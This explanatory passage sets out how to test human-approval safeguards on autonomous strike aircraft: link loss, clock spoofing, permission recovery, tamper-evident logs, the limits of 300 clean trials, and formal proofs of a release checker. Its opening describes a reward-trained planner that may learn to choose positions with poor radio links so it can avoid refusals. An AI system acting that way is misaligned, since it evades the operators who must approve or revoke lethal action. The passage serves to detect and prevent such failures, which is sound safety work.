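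Testers can give a planner trained by reward a choice between two attack positions that are equally good except that one has a poor radio link. If the planner keeps choosing the one with the poor link, it may have learned to avoid refusals. The test can't prove the reason for the choice, but engineers should find it before the aircraft carries a weapon.

### Expired requests and broken links

To test expiry, testers should answer late and also deliberately set the clocks wrong, because the aircraft's clock and the ground station's may differ. If the aircraft's clock stops for 40 seconds and then resumes, a 60-second approval lasts 100 seconds. Many systems take their time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can falsify.

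Cutting the link once, halfway through a mission, isn't enough either. The correct behaviour depends on how far the request has got.

| When the link breaks | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before the request reaches a person | The aircraft holds. When the link returns, it reports what happened and sends a new request with fresh evidence |
| After the person approves, but before the yes arrives | The aircraft holds, and rejects the yes if it arrives too late |
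| After the yes arrives, but before the release | The aircraft follows its orders, which must state whether a yes still counts when nobody can revoke it |
| After the person revokes the yes, but before the revocation arrives | The display marks the revocation as unconfirmed until the aircraft acknowledges it |

Designers can easily miss the last two cases because every component may be working as intended. For example, the operator presses "revoke" and the screen shows "revoked", but the aircraft releases the bomb because it has not received the command.

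Testers then restore the link and watch how permissions return. In the Modern War Institute essay on recovering permissions, Oktenli recommends plotting the permission state throughout an electronic attack and notes that American test policy has not made this a standard measure. The plot should have one line for what the orders allow at each moment and another for what the software allows. The system fails wherever the software allows more than the orders do.

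If the recovery rule requires ten seconds of good signal, testers should try nine-second and eleven-second gaps in the jamming. Only the longer gap should restore the permission. They should also change the software version during the interruption to check that an old permission doesn't survive the update.

### Reconstructing decisions from the log

A log is a time-stamped record of what the system and the people did. The best way to test it is to give it to someone who wasn't at the trial. The tester picks 50 decisions at random, including refusals and expired requests, and asks the outsider to work out from the log who answered, what that person approved or refused, and what evidence they had. The tester then compares the outsider's answers with a separate recording of the trial.

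The log is most likely to fail by storing the wrong image. An aircraft may save a sharp image while sending a small, compressed version over a slow link. An investigator who finds only the sharp image will wonder how the general missed a bus that was a grey smudge on the general's screen. The log should record what the screen displayed and for how long, along with the software version, the orders in force and any request for another view.

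Part of the log should stay on the ground, since the aircraft may crash or the enemy may capture it. Each entry can contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that if anyone deletes or alters an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. Engineers can then rerun the checker on the logged inputs. If a deterministic checker reaches a different verdict, either the log is incomplete or the checker has a fault.

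### Why 300 clean trials are not enough

Suppose a team runs 300 independent trials in which an aircraft could release a weapon without permission, and it never does. If the true chance of an unauthorised release is *p* in each trial, then

Chance of no unauthorised release in 300 trials = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of a system getting through the whole series is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So, at 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. It may well be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't establish that. At 1 per cent, a force that faced 100 such situations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one unauthorised release.

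A handy approximation is that *n* clean trials leave room for a rate of about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Autonomous Warrior had seven simulated trials. Flying three million missions to test a bomb rack is impractical, and even simulated trials count only if they are independent. Running one scenario 300 times with the same weather, truck and timing is closer to one trial than to 300. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an enemy will look for conditions the testers left out.

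The bench test of 256 combinations isn't enough, because the order of events also matters. If eight kinds of event can occur, such as a yes, a revocation or a lost link, there are more than a billion possible sequences of ten events. Engineers also need a mathematical proof that the checker cannot order a release without a valid yes, whatever the sequence. One way to prove this is to have a program explore every state the checker can be in. A checker with 20 true-or-false variables has at most about a million states, which a computer can examine quickly. A planner that uses machine learning has far too many states to examine this way, which is another reason to keep the checker separate and small.

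A proof depends on its assumptions, which may include that the clock is right, that nobody has stolen the general's signing key and that the rack responds only to the checker. If the written rule omits expiry, the proof will still succeed, because it shows only that the software follows the rule. Engineers still need trials on the real aircraft to test the assumptions, and they have to repeat the proof whenever they change the checker. The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. A new planner should be one trigger, even if the checker stays the same, because operators may not recognise the new planner's mistakes.

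No proof can cover the operator's behavior, but a few hundred trials are much more informative here. If operators catch about three-quarters of 300 wrong proposals, the estimate is accurate to within about five percentage points, provided their answers are reasonably independent. That is precise enough to tell whether a new display or another week of training makes a worthwhile difference.
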